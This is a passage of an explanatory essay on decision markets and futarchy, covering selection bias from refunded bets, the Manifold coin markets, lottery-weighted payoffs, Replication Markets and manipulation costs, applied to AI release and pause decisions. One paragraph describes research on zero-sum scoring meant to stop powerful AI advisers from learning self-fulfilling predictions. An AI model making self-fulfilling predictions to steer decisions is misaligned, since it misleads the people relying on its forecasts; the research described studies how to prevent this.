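and the buyer should bid up to 48 cents for a coin that she believes has a 40% chance of heads.

Inflated prices can give the worse option the higher price, as in Dynomight's last example, which has two coins. Everyone knows that coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After a week of trading, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for coin B. She will collect $1 if other people work out that it always lands heads, and if they work out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

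An AI laboratory could face the same choice between an older model with a well-measured failure rate and a new one that is either very safe or badly flawed. If tests on the new model are due before the market closes, traders will favour it until the results arrive, because they expect a refund if it fails them.

### Can a different payout formula fix it?

Dynomight also gives a theorem that no change to the payouts will solve the problem. A trader pays a price x, the final market price is y, the outcome is z, and she receives f(x, y, z). The function f can be anything, except that if y is below a threshold c, nobody takes the action and she gets x back. Suppose two traders hold the following beliefs.

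- They agree on the chance that the final price falls below c, which is greater than zero.
- They agree on how final prices and outcomes are jointly distributed when the price is at or above c.
- They disagree about the average outcome that the action would have when the price is below c.

Both traders expect the same payout under every possible f, because the payout depends on the outcome only in the cases where they agree. But they disagree about what would happen if somebody simply took the action, so no f can lead both to bid their true estimates. For instance, two traders might agree that a coin has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold and that coins which reach it land heads 60% of the time. One thinks a coin that falls short would land heads 20% of the time, and the other thinks 40%. Their overall estimates for the coin are 40% and 50%, but the contract is worth the same to both.

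The first version of the proof assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. A commenter pointed out that f might depend on something other than the average, so Dynomight replaced this with the stronger assumption about the joint distribution.

With that correction the proof works, but it does not show that a market will choose badly. The two traders in the example disagree only about coins that the market turns down, which the organiser won't flip. Another commenter objected that a real decision market compares two prices and has no fixed threshold. Dynomight replied that the proof also covers a varying threshold. It is harder to answer the commenter's other objection, that a decision market doesn't need truthful bids as long as the best option ends up with the highest price.

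The theorem also depends on the refund. If the organiser might flip a coin regardless of its price, traders could win or lose money on their beliefs about unpopular coins, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem therefore does not rule out lotteries as a remedy.

### The coins on Manifold

In June and July 2025, Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the two-coin example into real markets. Hanson reproduces the rules. Everyone knew the odds for both coins. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, Bailey would reveal whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails. He would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the bets on the other.

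According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B up to about 90 cents, although they all knew it had a 59% chance of heads. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

A short calculation explains the 90 cents. Let M be the price of coin B, and let q be the chance that traders get a refund if it is the always-tails kind. A buyer gains 1 − M if the coin always lands heads, and loses M if it always lands tails and Bailey flips it anyway. She breaks even when

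0.59 × (1 − M) = 0.41 × (1 − q) × M, which gives M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

M is 59 cents if there is no chance of a refund and $1 if a refund is certain. A price of 90 cents implies that q is about 84%, so traders thought the market would probably reject an always-tails coin.

Coin B turned out to be the always-heads kind, so there was no bad news to make its price crash, and nobody saw whether traders would have sold it in time if there had been. This was also only one market, with play money and unusual rules. Still, Dynomight had predicted the result, and the difference between 90 cents and 59 is large.

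The newsletter post accepts the result but doubts that it reveals much about futarchy in general. It compares the set-up to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that people can guard against. It objects that real traders never know the exact odds, that hidden facts about real options seldom come out just before a vote, and that officials could consult several markets instead of obeying one. Exact odds make the error easy to see but do little to cause it, since any q above about 4% makes coin B worth more than 60 cents. Scheduled revelations aren't that rare for AI either, since laboratories often have safety tests under way while they decide about a release, and legislatures wait for official inquiries.

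### A wrong price and a right choice

Bailey's markets were a good way to choose a coin, despite the misleading price. Always flipping coin A gives heads 60% of the time. Waiting for the revelation and then flipping the coin with the higher price means flipping coin B if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise, so the chance of heads is

0.59 × 100% + 0.41 × 60% = 83.6%.

The 90-cent price was a wrong estimate of what would happen if somebody flipped coin B. It did no harm because Bailey didn't act on it until traders had learned what kind of coin it was.

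Several readers of Dynomight's essay turned this into a general defence. One imagined a market for choosing a cancer treatment. In this example, amputating the patient's left leg is the best option if scans show a particular result, which has a 1% chance of happening, and a terrible option otherwise. While amputation is far from winning, traders can safely buy contracts on it, because they will almost certainly get a refund and will make a large profit if the scans do show that result. The contract price is therefore too high as a forecast for this patient. But if amputation came close to winning before the scans were done, anyone holding those contracts would expect to lose money and would sell.

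The same commenter described a trader who believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads and accidentally pushes its price from 40 cents to 51, just past the threshold of 50, five minutes before the close. She knows that her own mistake raised the price, so she would be unreasonable to infer that somebody must know the coin is good, and she should sell. A trader whose own bid determines the decision can learn nothing from it, so her conditional and causal estimates are the same.

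Dynomight agreed that a bidder who knows she will be last has a reason to bid what she believes. But traders might then all wait until the final seconds, and a market where nobody reveals their beliefs until the end pools knowledge poorly. Dynomight also insisted that traders have different beliefs and that each would revise hers on learning the closing price. That explains why they don't bid their current beliefs before the close, but it doesn't show that the market will choose the wrong option once the price reflects those beliefs.

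This defence supports the market's choice but not the prices of the losing options. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives another reason to distrust those prices. If an option trades at 10% and a trader thinks the right figure is 5%, she expects the option to lose and her bet to be refunded whatever she does, so she has little reason to bet the price down. After a binding market rejects a licensing law, the with-law price is therefore not a reliable estimate of what the law would have done. A legislature weighing the benefits of licensing against its cost needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a ranking of the two options doesn't provide.

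### Hanson's order of events

Hanson agrees that Dynomight's coins produce badly biased prices, but he attributes the bias to information that arrives after the price is set and before the decision is made. If no information can arrive in that interval, the bias cannot arise.

He works through Bailey's version with a decision tree in which traders end up favouring the wrong coin a fraction α of the time, whether coin B turns out to be good or bad. The fair price of coin B before the revelation is then

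0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

The price is $1 if traders never make a mistake and about 90 cents if they make one 14% of the time. It falls to the correct 59 cents only if they make one 50% of the time, at which point the choice doesn't depend on what the coin is like.

The last-trader defence assumes that people know when trading will end. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which they don't. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, he settles the markets immediately; if it is 2, he reveals the nature of coin B; otherwise nothing changes. The revelation and the settlement are equally likely to come first, so q is 50% as long as coin B is ahead, and the break-even formula gives a price of 74 cents. If the settlement comes first, the organiser flips coin B without knowing its nature, although coin A is better.

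In that example the mistake costs only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. If coin B had just a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind, its break-even price would be

0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.5) = 62 cents.

It would still beat coin A, so in this case a binding market would get the choice wrong as well as the price. Half the time, the organiser would flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads when he could have flipped one with a 60% chance. Traders couldn't fix this by selling contracts on coin B until the price fell below 60 cents. At that price, he would flip coin B only after revealing that it always lands heads, so the contracts would be worth $1 and people would rush to buy them.

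Hanson's solution is to open a new decision market just before each moment when the organiser might act, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. With the original odds, the first two would trade at 60 and 59 cents, because no news could arrive before the flip. If the revelation were certain to come before the next decision, waiting would trade at about 84 cents, the value of choosing later with full knowledge. The organiser would wait, with good reason. But the price of waiting is only right if traders expect the later markets to work too.

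A laboratory could use the same options for a finished model. In the earlier release example there was a 20% chance of a serious fault, and the average risk of an incident on release was 7.6%. Suppose the laboratory promises to release the model if the risk price is below 5 cents at the close, and its tests, which will find any fault, are due the day before. Suppose too that traders see a 10% chance that the laboratory will close the market early, before the tests, to get ahead of a competitor. The fair price before the tests is

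(0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.7 cents.

If the laboratory does close early, it will release the model because 2.7 is below 5, although the risk at that moment is 7.6%. With Hanson's three options, the price for an immediate release would be 7.6 cents and the laboratory would hold the model back. (The contracts would also have to give some credit for the benefits of a release. If they counted only incidents, waiting for ever would always look best.)

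A rule that averages prices over time has the same problem. The licensing rule described earlier used the average price over the final week. Traders on the first day of that week would know that later news would move the remaining days' prices, and therefore the decision. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends measuring prices over a short, publicly known period and paying traders more for information just beforehand, so that any news comes out before the measurement starts. However, a short period makes the price easier to manipulate.

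### Can traders' own beliefs bias the result?

All of these examples involve a fact revealed from outside, such as the nature of a coin or the result of a test. The 2026 essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the bolder claim that traders' shared beliefs can produce the bias by themselves, even if the market makes the decision.

Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would make the country slightly worse off, but traders may think that a market would approve it only if the economy were strong. They will then pay more for contracts on welfare with the statue than for contracts on welfare without it, so the market will approve it. The market would reject a bailout, even though it might help, because traders would take its approval as a sign that a crisis was coming. A pause on AI training would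 presumably be rejected for the same reason.

The essay's model has two states of the economy. In this numerical case, welfare is 100 if the economy is strong and 50 if it is weak, each with a 50% chance, and the statue lowers welfare by 2 either way. Suppose the market approves the statue 80% of the time in a strong economy and 20% of the time in a weak one. The conditional prices are then

with the statue: 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 48 = 88,

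without the statue: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60.

The statue appears to raise welfare by 28 when it actually lowers it by 2.

These figures follow from the model's assumptions, but the 80% and 20% are themselves assumed rather than derived from how people would trade. Under a binding rule, the statue is approved only if its price is higher at the close. If everyone knows by then that the economy is strong, the prices are 98 with the statue and 100 without it. If everyone knows that the economy is weak, they are 48 and 50, and if nobody knows either way, they are 73 and 75. News that everyone shares moves both prices together without changing which is higher, so the statue is rejected in every case and its approval can't be a sign of a strong economy.

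A superstition could also survive in a different way. Suppose the price is 73 with the statue and 50 without it, because traders believe that only a desperate country would turn the statue down. The market approves the statue every time and the exchange refunds every bet on rejection, so nobody loses money on the belief. A rich trader could end this at a profit by buying rejection contracts until their price rose from 50 to above 73. The market would then reject the statue, and her contracts would be worth 75. Small traders acting alone couldn't move the price that far, so they would only get a refund.

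The essay's argument is stronger when traders still hold private information at the close. Each trader then has to guess what the result will reveal about the others' information, and a shared belief about what approval means can influence the bids. As the essay points out, scattered information is also the main reason for wanting a market. Its explanation of why such beliefs last is less convincing. It argues that they suit informed traders because, if bad news about the economy makes rejection more likely, someone with such news can put all her money into the rejection market instead of splitting it between two. But to profit from bad news, she has to sell rejection contracts, which lowers their price and makes approval more likely, and if approval wins, she gets a refund. The strategy works only for people whose trades are too small to affect the decision.

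So the essay identifies a way a binding market can go wrong, but it doesn't establish its claim that this is the normal result. How often it would happen depends on how much information traders still haven't revealed when the market closes and whether any of them can afford to overturn a mistaken consensus. Theory can't settle either question, because both are about how traders behave.

### Experiments so far

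*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also describes a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors in which Manifold's traders used futarchy to beat a player called Tumbles 4–3. Before each round, Tumbles locked in a move and sent it to a third party. Three markets then opened, one for each move, on whether the traders would win the match if they played that move. The traders played the move with the highest price. Tumbles could also bet in these markets, except in the last 12 hours of a round, and so could try to mislead the other traders.

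That result is almost no evidence, since picking moves at random would win half of such matches, and the newsletter doesn't claim much for it either. The contest does show that a crowd can run a binding market for several rounds against an opponent who knows the answer and is free to trade.

Hanson wrote in *Decision Selection Bias* that theory had limits and that he hoped to run laboratory experiments soon to find robust ways of turning a history of prices into a decision. No results from those experiments have appeared. In another laboratory study, participants used his automated market maker to trade in a conditional market and could deliberately influence the decision. In the first sessions, where all participants were fully informed, some groups coordinated perfectly and made the best possible choice, but others failed to coordinate, and the task was mentally demanding. The experimenters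 have not yet added uninformed traders. These sessions suggest that people can find a binding market difficult even without the problem Dynomight describes, but they don't measure the size of that problem.

### Who could make the market binding?

All of this assumes that the decision maker is willing to follow the market price. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post that defends futarchy with a scheme of random cancellations, gives the example of someone who fears that Apple will sue her. She wants to know her chances in court if it does, but she can't commit Apple to following the scheme. Binding rules have the same limitation. A safety group could open a market on what will happen if a company releases its next model, but the company would still decide for its own reasons, so the market would only be advisory and would have all the confounders of an advisory market.

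Even a laboratory willing to let the market decide would probably want its safety team to keep a veto, because it would be reckless to promise to release a model whatever the team found after the market closed. But with a veto, the team's private tests again determine which releases go ahead. Traders will expect the team to block a faulty model and their trades to be refunded, so the risk price in the release example will drop back to 2 cents. To avoid this, the team would have to finish its tests before the market closed and either publish the results or trade on them.

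## Can the market be designed so that its prices show causal effects?

Refunds distort prices in both advisory and binding markets. They also cause a simpler problem that doesn't depend on hidden information. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied an organisation that always takes the action with the best forecast. They found that an expert with no stake in the decision, who wants only to maximise her payment for accuracy, can still gain by lying.

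Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. Current prices give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, the exchange cancels the bets on A, and she earns nothing. So she also pushes B's price below 70%. The manager hires A, and the exchange pays her for improving the forecast about A. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, that improvement is worth on average

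100 × (0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4)) = $2.16.

Her false forecast about B costs her nothing, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

Refunds can also discourage an expert from reporting bad news about the favourite. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company switches to wind, so her trade on solar is refunded and she earns nothing for the correction. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she profits, even though solar is the worse investment. She would earn 96% as much from a smaller lie, lowering solar's chance to just above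 2/5 so that it stays in the lead.

A laboratory that always released the model version with the lowest forecast risk would face the same difficulty. A researcher who found a flaw in the leading version would earn nothing for reporting it if her report led the laboratory to release another version. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make all traders honest when the decision maker always chooses the action with the best forecast.

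### Paying according to the odds

In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the decision maker chooses by a lottery that gives every action some chance, and the exchange divides each payoff by the chance that the chosen action had. Suppose the developer with the higher price has a 95% chance of getting the job and the other has a 5% chance. Payoffs on the first are then multiplied by about 1.05 and those on the second by 20. The table gives the expert's expected profit under different rules.

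| | Honest about both | Honest about A, lowers B to 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Manager always hires the favourite | $0 | $2.16 |
| 95/5 lottery, ordinary payoffs | $0.11 | $1.90 |
| 95/5 lottery, payoffs divided by the odds | $2.16 | −$0.91 |

With a lottery alone, the expert still profits more from lying than from being honest. With the adjusted payoffs, she earns $2.16 for what she knows about A, whichever developer is more likely to get the job. Lying about B now costs her $3.07 on average, because B might still get the job, and her losses would then be 20 times as large.

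In general, if an action has probability d and her forecast about it has an expected score of s, her expected payoff is

d × (s / d) = s.

The probability cancels, so she has nothing to gain by changing it. She is in the same position as if the manager could hire both developers and settle every bet. Chen and colleagues compare the method to grading by a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he rarely picks, unless he might pick any question and gives more weight to those he is less likely to pick.

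The exchange needs the lottery to get honest forecasts about every action. If two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being taken, they expect the same payoff from any given report, so no formula can make honesty the best strategy for both. Dynomight's theorem about payout formulas relies on much the same fact.

### Correcting selection bias

Chen and colleagues designed these payoffs to prevent lying, but the payoffs also remove selection bias. Take Bolton Bailey's coin B, which had a 59% chance of always landing heads. Suppose he had flipped the coin with the higher price 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time. If traders are sure to rank the coins correctly after he reveals what coin B is, an ordinary refunded bet on coin B is worth

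(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 96 cents.

If Bailey divides the payoffs by the odds, the 0.95 and the 0.05 cancel. The price is then 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41), or 59 cents, which is correct.

The method also corrects the misleading 23-cent price for a pause on AI training. Suppose that the legislators in that example heard their secret briefing, publicly set the odds of a pause at 60% in a dangerous world or 10% in a benign one, and then drew lots. The exchange would multiply payoffs on a pause by 1/0.6 or by 10, and the fair price would equal the risk under an imposed pause:

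0.3 × 0.6 × (1/0.6) × 30% + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 × 4% = 11.8%.

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting and use it to estimate the effect of a treatment that some patients were more likely to receive than others.

Officials can therefore still use private information, provided they use it only to set the odds and let the draw determine the action. They don't have to announce a rule beforehand. Chen and colleagues point out that a decision maker can look at the final prices, choose any odds above zero for each action, and pay traders according to those odds. But the decision maker has to hold a real draw at known odds. A market estimate that the legislature has a 60% chance of voting for a pause can't replace the draw, because calculating the payoffs requires the exact probability in each possible world, which nobody knows.

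The proofs assume that traders care only about their average winnings, have no outside interest in the decision and consider one forecast at a time. Someone who plans to trade repeatedly might still mislead others early on to profit from correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) found in simulations that computer traders paid in this way could learn to pool private information for a decision. Such traders follow whatever earns the most on average, but people may not when they are offered unlikely bets at high stakes.

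### What a 5% chance costs

A sponsor who opens a two-outcome logarithmic market at 50%, with the liquidity parameter b set to $100, can lose at most $69. If the chosen action had only a 5% chance of being selected, the exchange multiplies every payoff by 20, which raises the maximum loss to about $1,390. At a 1% chance, the maximum loss is $6,930. A sponsor who wants a price that is hard to move might set b at $10,000, and would then need about $139,000 in reserve to cover an action with a 5% chance of being selected.

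The sponsor's average payment stays the same because the large payoffs are rare. Chen and colleagues show how to choose the probabilities with a fixed budget. For each action, the sponsor divides the most it could owe before adjustment by its budget. The result is the smallest probability it can give that action without risking going over budget. If the sponsor could owe $69 and has a budget of $10,000, the minimum is about 0.7%. Every action gets its minimum, and the favourite also gets whatever probability is left.

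Traders also face larger gains and losses. The security researcher in the licensing example, who moved a forecast from 12% to 20%, stood to win $51 or lose $9.53. If the law had a 5% chance of being picked in the draw, she would stand to win $1,022 or lose $191, and 19 times out of 20 she would neither win nor lose anything. Many people with useful knowledge would turn down a bet like that.

The lottery will also sometimes select the worse action. The average harm is the chance of this multiplied by how much worse that action is. If the risk of an incident is 11.8% with a pause and 15.5% without one, a 5% chance of going without a pause adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk. That might be acceptable in return for good advice. But a model with a serious fault had a 30% risk of causing an incident if released, and the same lottery would make the laboratory release one in 20 of the models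 it knew to be faulty. The laboratory could lower the chance to one in 1,000, but the sponsor's $69 limit would then rise to about $69,000.

Chen and colleagues doubt that managers would keep such a promise. A manager prefers the faster developer, and offering to risk hiring the slower one is "simply not credible behavior". She already has her forecasts by the time of the draw, so she can only lose by obeying it. If traders expect her to ignore an unwelcome result, the payoffs no longer reward honesty. An outside body could run the draw with random numbers that anyone can check, but it couldn't make a legislature obey the result.

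### Hanson's dice and random rejections

Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions would solve the problem. In a 2006 article that he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines a decision maker who rolls two dice. If both show a one, a coin flip determines whether the policy changes. Otherwise the decision maker chooses as usual. Traders bet on the outcome conditional on double ones and heads, and separately on the outcome conditional on double ones and tails. The dice and the coin are unrelated to how dangerous the world is, so these prices show the causal effect no matter how officials make their ordinary decisions.

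The decision maker keeps control 35 times out of 36, but each bet stands only one time in 72. A trader who would expect to make $2 from a bet that stood can therefore expect only about 3 cents from placing it. The exchange could raise the stakes to compensate, but then the sponsor would again need a large reserve.

Hanson has more recently suggested that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He thinks that occasionally dropping a good change does much less harm than adopting a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, so that only the prices for adopting one might be biased. A commenter asked whether the market wouldn't have to be conditional on the decision being random.

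The pause example shows that the commenter's doubt is justified. In 10,000 copies of the situation, the legislature pauses 2,500 times. If a draw cancels 5% of these pauses, 125 copies join the 7,500 that already had no pause. The incident rate without a pause rises only from 10.6% to 10.9%, but the correct figure is 15.5%. Hanson's version would come close to the correct figure only if the proposal was almost certain to pass, since most rejections would then be random.

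Bets that stood only if the draw cancelled a pause would be more useful. Comparing their price with the ordinary with-pause price would show the 7.5-point reduction in risk that a pause achieves in the cases where this legislature would adopt one. It would not show that a pause would lower the risk by only about 2.4 points in the other cases, most of which are benign. Bets on a cancelled pause would also stand only 1.25% of the time, so the exchange would have to multiply payoffs by 80 to give traders their usual incentive. Hanson wrote in a note added to his post in January 2026 that Scott Alexander thinks he has a solution to selection bias, but the note doesn't describe it.

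### Replication Markets

A lottery is easier to accept when an organisation can act in only a few cases. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project for DARPA, the American defence research agency, which wanted credibility scores for about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Other researchers could repeat only about 100 of the studies from scratch and check about 150 more against existing data. Traders who guessed which studies would be tested might ignore the rest. If prices influenced the selection, traders might also push for tests of the studies where they stood to win the most.

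Under the project's design, every study has some chance of being checked. The simplest rule is a flat 5%. If researchers check a study that had probability p of being checked, the exchange multiplies payoffs on it by 1/p. Bets on unchecked studies pay nothing. In four earlier projects, in which researchers repeated every study, markets correctly predicted the result for 73% of 104 studies, so traders know something about the subject. By the time of the paper, the DARPA project had run markets on 500 claims.

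These traders were forecasting what a check would find, and a check doesn't change whether the original finding was true. So the project is a model for choosing what to check, but it provides little evidence about how well traders can predict a policy's effects. Liu and colleagues suggest using the same method on AI research, where a conference could spot-check the papers that traders expect to fail.

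### Prepaid shares

With adjusted payoffs, a trader who makes a bad forecast about an unlikely action can owe a large debt. Wang and Pfeiffer avoid this with prepaid shares. Each share pays $1 divided by the action's probability if the organisation takes that action and the outcome occurs. In all other cases it pays nothing, and there are no refunds. If a pause has a 5% chance, a share in "pause and incident" pays $20. Someone who puts the risk of an incident at 12% values it at

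0.05 × 0.12 × $20 = 12 cents,

so its price still matches her forecast.

Suppose that b is $100 and that a trader raises a forecast from 50% to 88% for an action that has a 5% chance. The most that each side can lose on this trade is:

| | Adjusted scoring rule | Prepaid shares |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | $2,868 | $143 |
| Sponsor | $1,132 | $3,857 |

Prepaid shares are much safer for the trader, but they remove the fixed limit on the sponsor's losses. When an outcome is almost certain given the unlikely action, its shares cost about $1 each and pay $20 if that action is chosen. A trader could buy another 1,000 of them, paying $1,000 for a 5% chance of nearly $20,000. Her purchase would add almost nothing to the forecast, but the sponsor would have to be able to pay her. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

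### Designs without a lottery

An organisation that insists on always taking the best-looking action can still get honest advice by asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying her a share of the result. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of scheme works whenever a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences, which covers anyone who wants the highest expected value. For example, a laboratory could pay an adviser 1% of some measure of a model's benefits minus its harms, and her most profitable recommendation would be the laboratory's best option. But she would have little reason to estimate carefully what the rejected options would have done, and the laboratory would lose the knowledge that a market can gather from many people.

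Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, keep the crowd but have it forecast something else. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two safeguards and has secretly tested one of them. It asks outside researchers for the chance that each safeguard passed such a test, and scores their forecasts for the one it tested. It can pay them immediately, and their pay doesn't depend on which safeguard it adopts. If the test and a researcher's own evidence are each right two-thirds of the time, and her evidence favours the safeguard that the laboratory tested, she should put the chance of a pass at

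2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 56%.

The laboratory then combines the forecasts with its own result and adopts the better safeguard. An organisation without its own evidence could pay an adviser a share of its profits to reveal her evidence, or pay two people when they agree with each other and penalise them for agreeing blindly. The participants must not collude. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic version in a simulation with three computer agents. After about five million rounds of training, the system chose as well as a model that had all the private information.

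The weakness for AI safety is that traders earn money by predicting the test result, so a researcher who knows of a fault that the test will miss has a financial incentive to forecast a pass. The laboratory also has to know how test results relate to harm in use, which is often what it wanted to learn from the market.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes zero-sum scoring, which pays each of two predictors her own score minus the other's. When they disagree, the decision maker acts on the more optimistic forecast. Suppose a manager is choosing between two developers, and both predictors know that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. If one predictor claims that B's chance is only 60%, the manager believes the other and hires B, and the one who lied loses $9.15 on average under the logarithmic rule with b at $100. If she instead gives A a 95% chance, the manager hires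 A, but she loses $32.38 on average. She can't gain by steering the manager towards either developer, because the other predictor's forecasts for both are correct. The paper also proves that only zero-sum competition can produce this result with a symmetric scoring rule and no lottery.

The argument assumes that both predictors have the same information, which is more realistic for two copies of an AI model than for a crowd of traders. The paper proposes the method as a way to get safe advice from powerful AI systems, which might otherwise learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. In a toy experiment, models trained with the zero-sum objective didn't learn to do this, even where it would have been to their advantage. But two copies of one model may make the same mistake, and neither has much reason to study an option that both expect the decision maker to reject. A legislature that wants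 to know how much a licensing law would help, and not only whether it is the best option, would still need to leave some chance of not passing it.

### Which AI interventions could be drawn by lot?

Safeguard settings are the easiest case. A laboratory deciding how readily to suspend suspicious accounts could give one account in 20 the less favoured setting, at little risk, and see the results within weeks. A laboratory that can run this trial hardly needs a market as well, but a market becomes useful when there are many more ideas than trials. With 200 proposed settings and the capacity to test ten, the laboratory could open a market on each, choose ten at random with better odds for the promising ones, and pay traders according to those odds. This would also give it honest estimates for the 190 settings it did not test. It would have to watch for misuse that moves from accounts with the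 strict setting to accounts with a lax one, since this would make the strict setting look better than it would be if every account had it.

A laboratory that releases a model in stages could vet applicants for early access and then choose among them by lottery. Traders could forecast how many security flaws a hospital would fix with and without early access. The comparison would cover only effects on the applicants. If a customer used the model to attack other organisations, the harm would fall equally on organisations with and without access, and the gap between the prices wouldn't show it.

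A regulator that can inspect only 5% of AI systems each year could copy Liu and colleagues' design almost unchanged, giving systems with alarming prices a higher chance of inspection. Choosing by lottery would disrupt its work little, because it has to leave 95% of systems uninspected anyway. The prices would forecast what inspectors would find. To learn whether inspections make systems safer, the regulator would need markets on later incidents, with bets on both inspected and uninspected systems. A funder could draw lots among the grant proposals close to its cut-off and have traders forecast what each team would produce with and without the money.

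A treaty or a single national law is a much worse candidate for randomisation, for political reasons more than statistical ones. A randomised trial needs many cases, but a market can work with one, because traders know when they set the price that the decision will be random. If a parliament truly let a single draw decide whether to pass a licensing law, with a 95% chance of passing, the prices for both options could show the law's causal effect. But legislators would have to accept the result even when a majority opposed it, and whoever lost the draw would demand another vote. If traders expected that vote to happen, they could not treat the draw as final. A treaty would also require several governments to accept the result. Legislators could more plausibly draw lots for details, such as the order in which companies have to comply, but those markets would show only the effects of the details.

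### Natural experiments

Even when nobody will hold a lottery for the sake of a market, a legal or administrative process sometimes includes one. Suppose a court will draw judges by lot to hear a challenge to a state's AI licensing law. Traders think the law has an 80% chance of surviving if the draw produces a sympathetic panel and a 30% chance otherwise. They put the risk of a serious incident at 17% with a sympathetic panel and 19% with an unsympathetic one. If the choice of judges can affect incidents only through the fate of the law, the effect of the law is

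(17 − 19) / (0.8 − 0.3) = −4 percentage points.

This is the method economists call instrumental variables, with market prices in place of data. The estimate applies to cases where the choice of panel changes the ruling. If both panels are equally likely, each bet stands half the time, so the exchange doesn't have to multiply the payoffs. But small pricing errors can change the estimate a lot. If each incident price were off by one cent, in opposite directions, the true effect could be anything from zero to a reduction of 8 points.

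Differences between states are less useful without such a draw. The states that pass AI laws first are probably those where voters or officials are most worried, so a market on each state's incidents, conditional on its own law, would have the same confounders as a national one. AI products also cross state borders. A company might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and then a law that worked well would produce no difference between states. Comparisons between states are therefore better suited to local uses of AI, such as systems that hospitals or landlords buy, than to the risk that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

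Laboratories also adopt different safeguards at different times, but the most cautious ones tend to adopt a new safeguard first. A market could instead use a delay unrelated to caution, such as a supplier delivering monitoring software to one laboratory six months late. Traders would have to believe the delay was accidental. The market would also need an outcome frequent enough to differ within six months, such as accounts being caught misusing a model, because most laboratories would have no serious incidents in that time with or without the software.

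## Can people with a stake in the decision buy the answer they want?

The payoffs described so far keep traders honest only if they care about nothing except their winnings. But the people who know most about an AI model usually care far more about whether the company releases it than about any bet. If a laboratory would gain $20 million from releasing a model this quarter, it could lose a few hundred thousand dollars in a market and still come out well ahead, as long as its trades changed the decision.

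In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes a price away from the truth has to make bad bets, and on average she loses money to whoever takes the other side. She risks less in a conditional market, because bets on an option are refunded if the decision maker rejects it. If she pushes up the price of an option and it is chosen, her bad bets stand, but she also gets the decision she wanted. She can also push down the price of the rival option, which costs her nothing if the rival is then rejected, because those bets are refunded.

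### The cost of moving a price

Suppose a regulator will let a laboratory release a model if a contract that pays $1 for an incident, conditional on release, is priced below 5 cents when the market closes. The true risk is 8%, and the contract is trading at 8 cents. The market's sponsor runs a logarithmic market maker with the liquidity parameter, b, set at $10,000.

The laboratory can lower the price to 4 cents by betting against an incident. It then loses 10,000 × ln(0.08/0.04), or $6,931, if an incident occurs, and gains 10,000 × ln(0.96/0.92), or $426, if none does. Its average loss is

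0.08 × 6,931 − 0.92 × 426 = $163.

So if nobody responds, a $20 million decision costs $163.

Other traders should buy, because a contract worth 8 cents now sells for 4. To hold the price down, the laboratory has to keep selling to them, losing an average of 4 cents per contract. With $20 million at stake, it could sell 500 million contracts before its expected loss exceeded what it stood to gain. To buy that many, the other traders would have to bet $20 million between them, with a 92% chance of losing all of it. The laboratory would also have to set aside 96 cents per contract to cover a possible payout, so it might run out of cash before it had sold 500 million.

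Refunds also weaken the incentive to push the price back up. Traders who push it above 5 cents stop the release and get their money back, but make no profit. Someone who wants to make money therefore has reason to stop buying just below 5 cents, so that the release goes ahead. A competitor or a safety group might keep buying because it wants to stop the release, but it also has a stake in the decision, and the price may then depend on which side has more money.

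A low price is worth less to the laboratory in an advisory market. If it would raise the chance of a release by only 10 percentage points, it is worth $2 million instead of $20 million, which is still far more than $163.

### Experiments with paid manipulators

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) published an early test of manipulation in an ordinary market. Their traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them could rule out one wrong amount and the rest could rule out the other, so together they knew the correct amount. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way the bonus would push the price and allowed for it.

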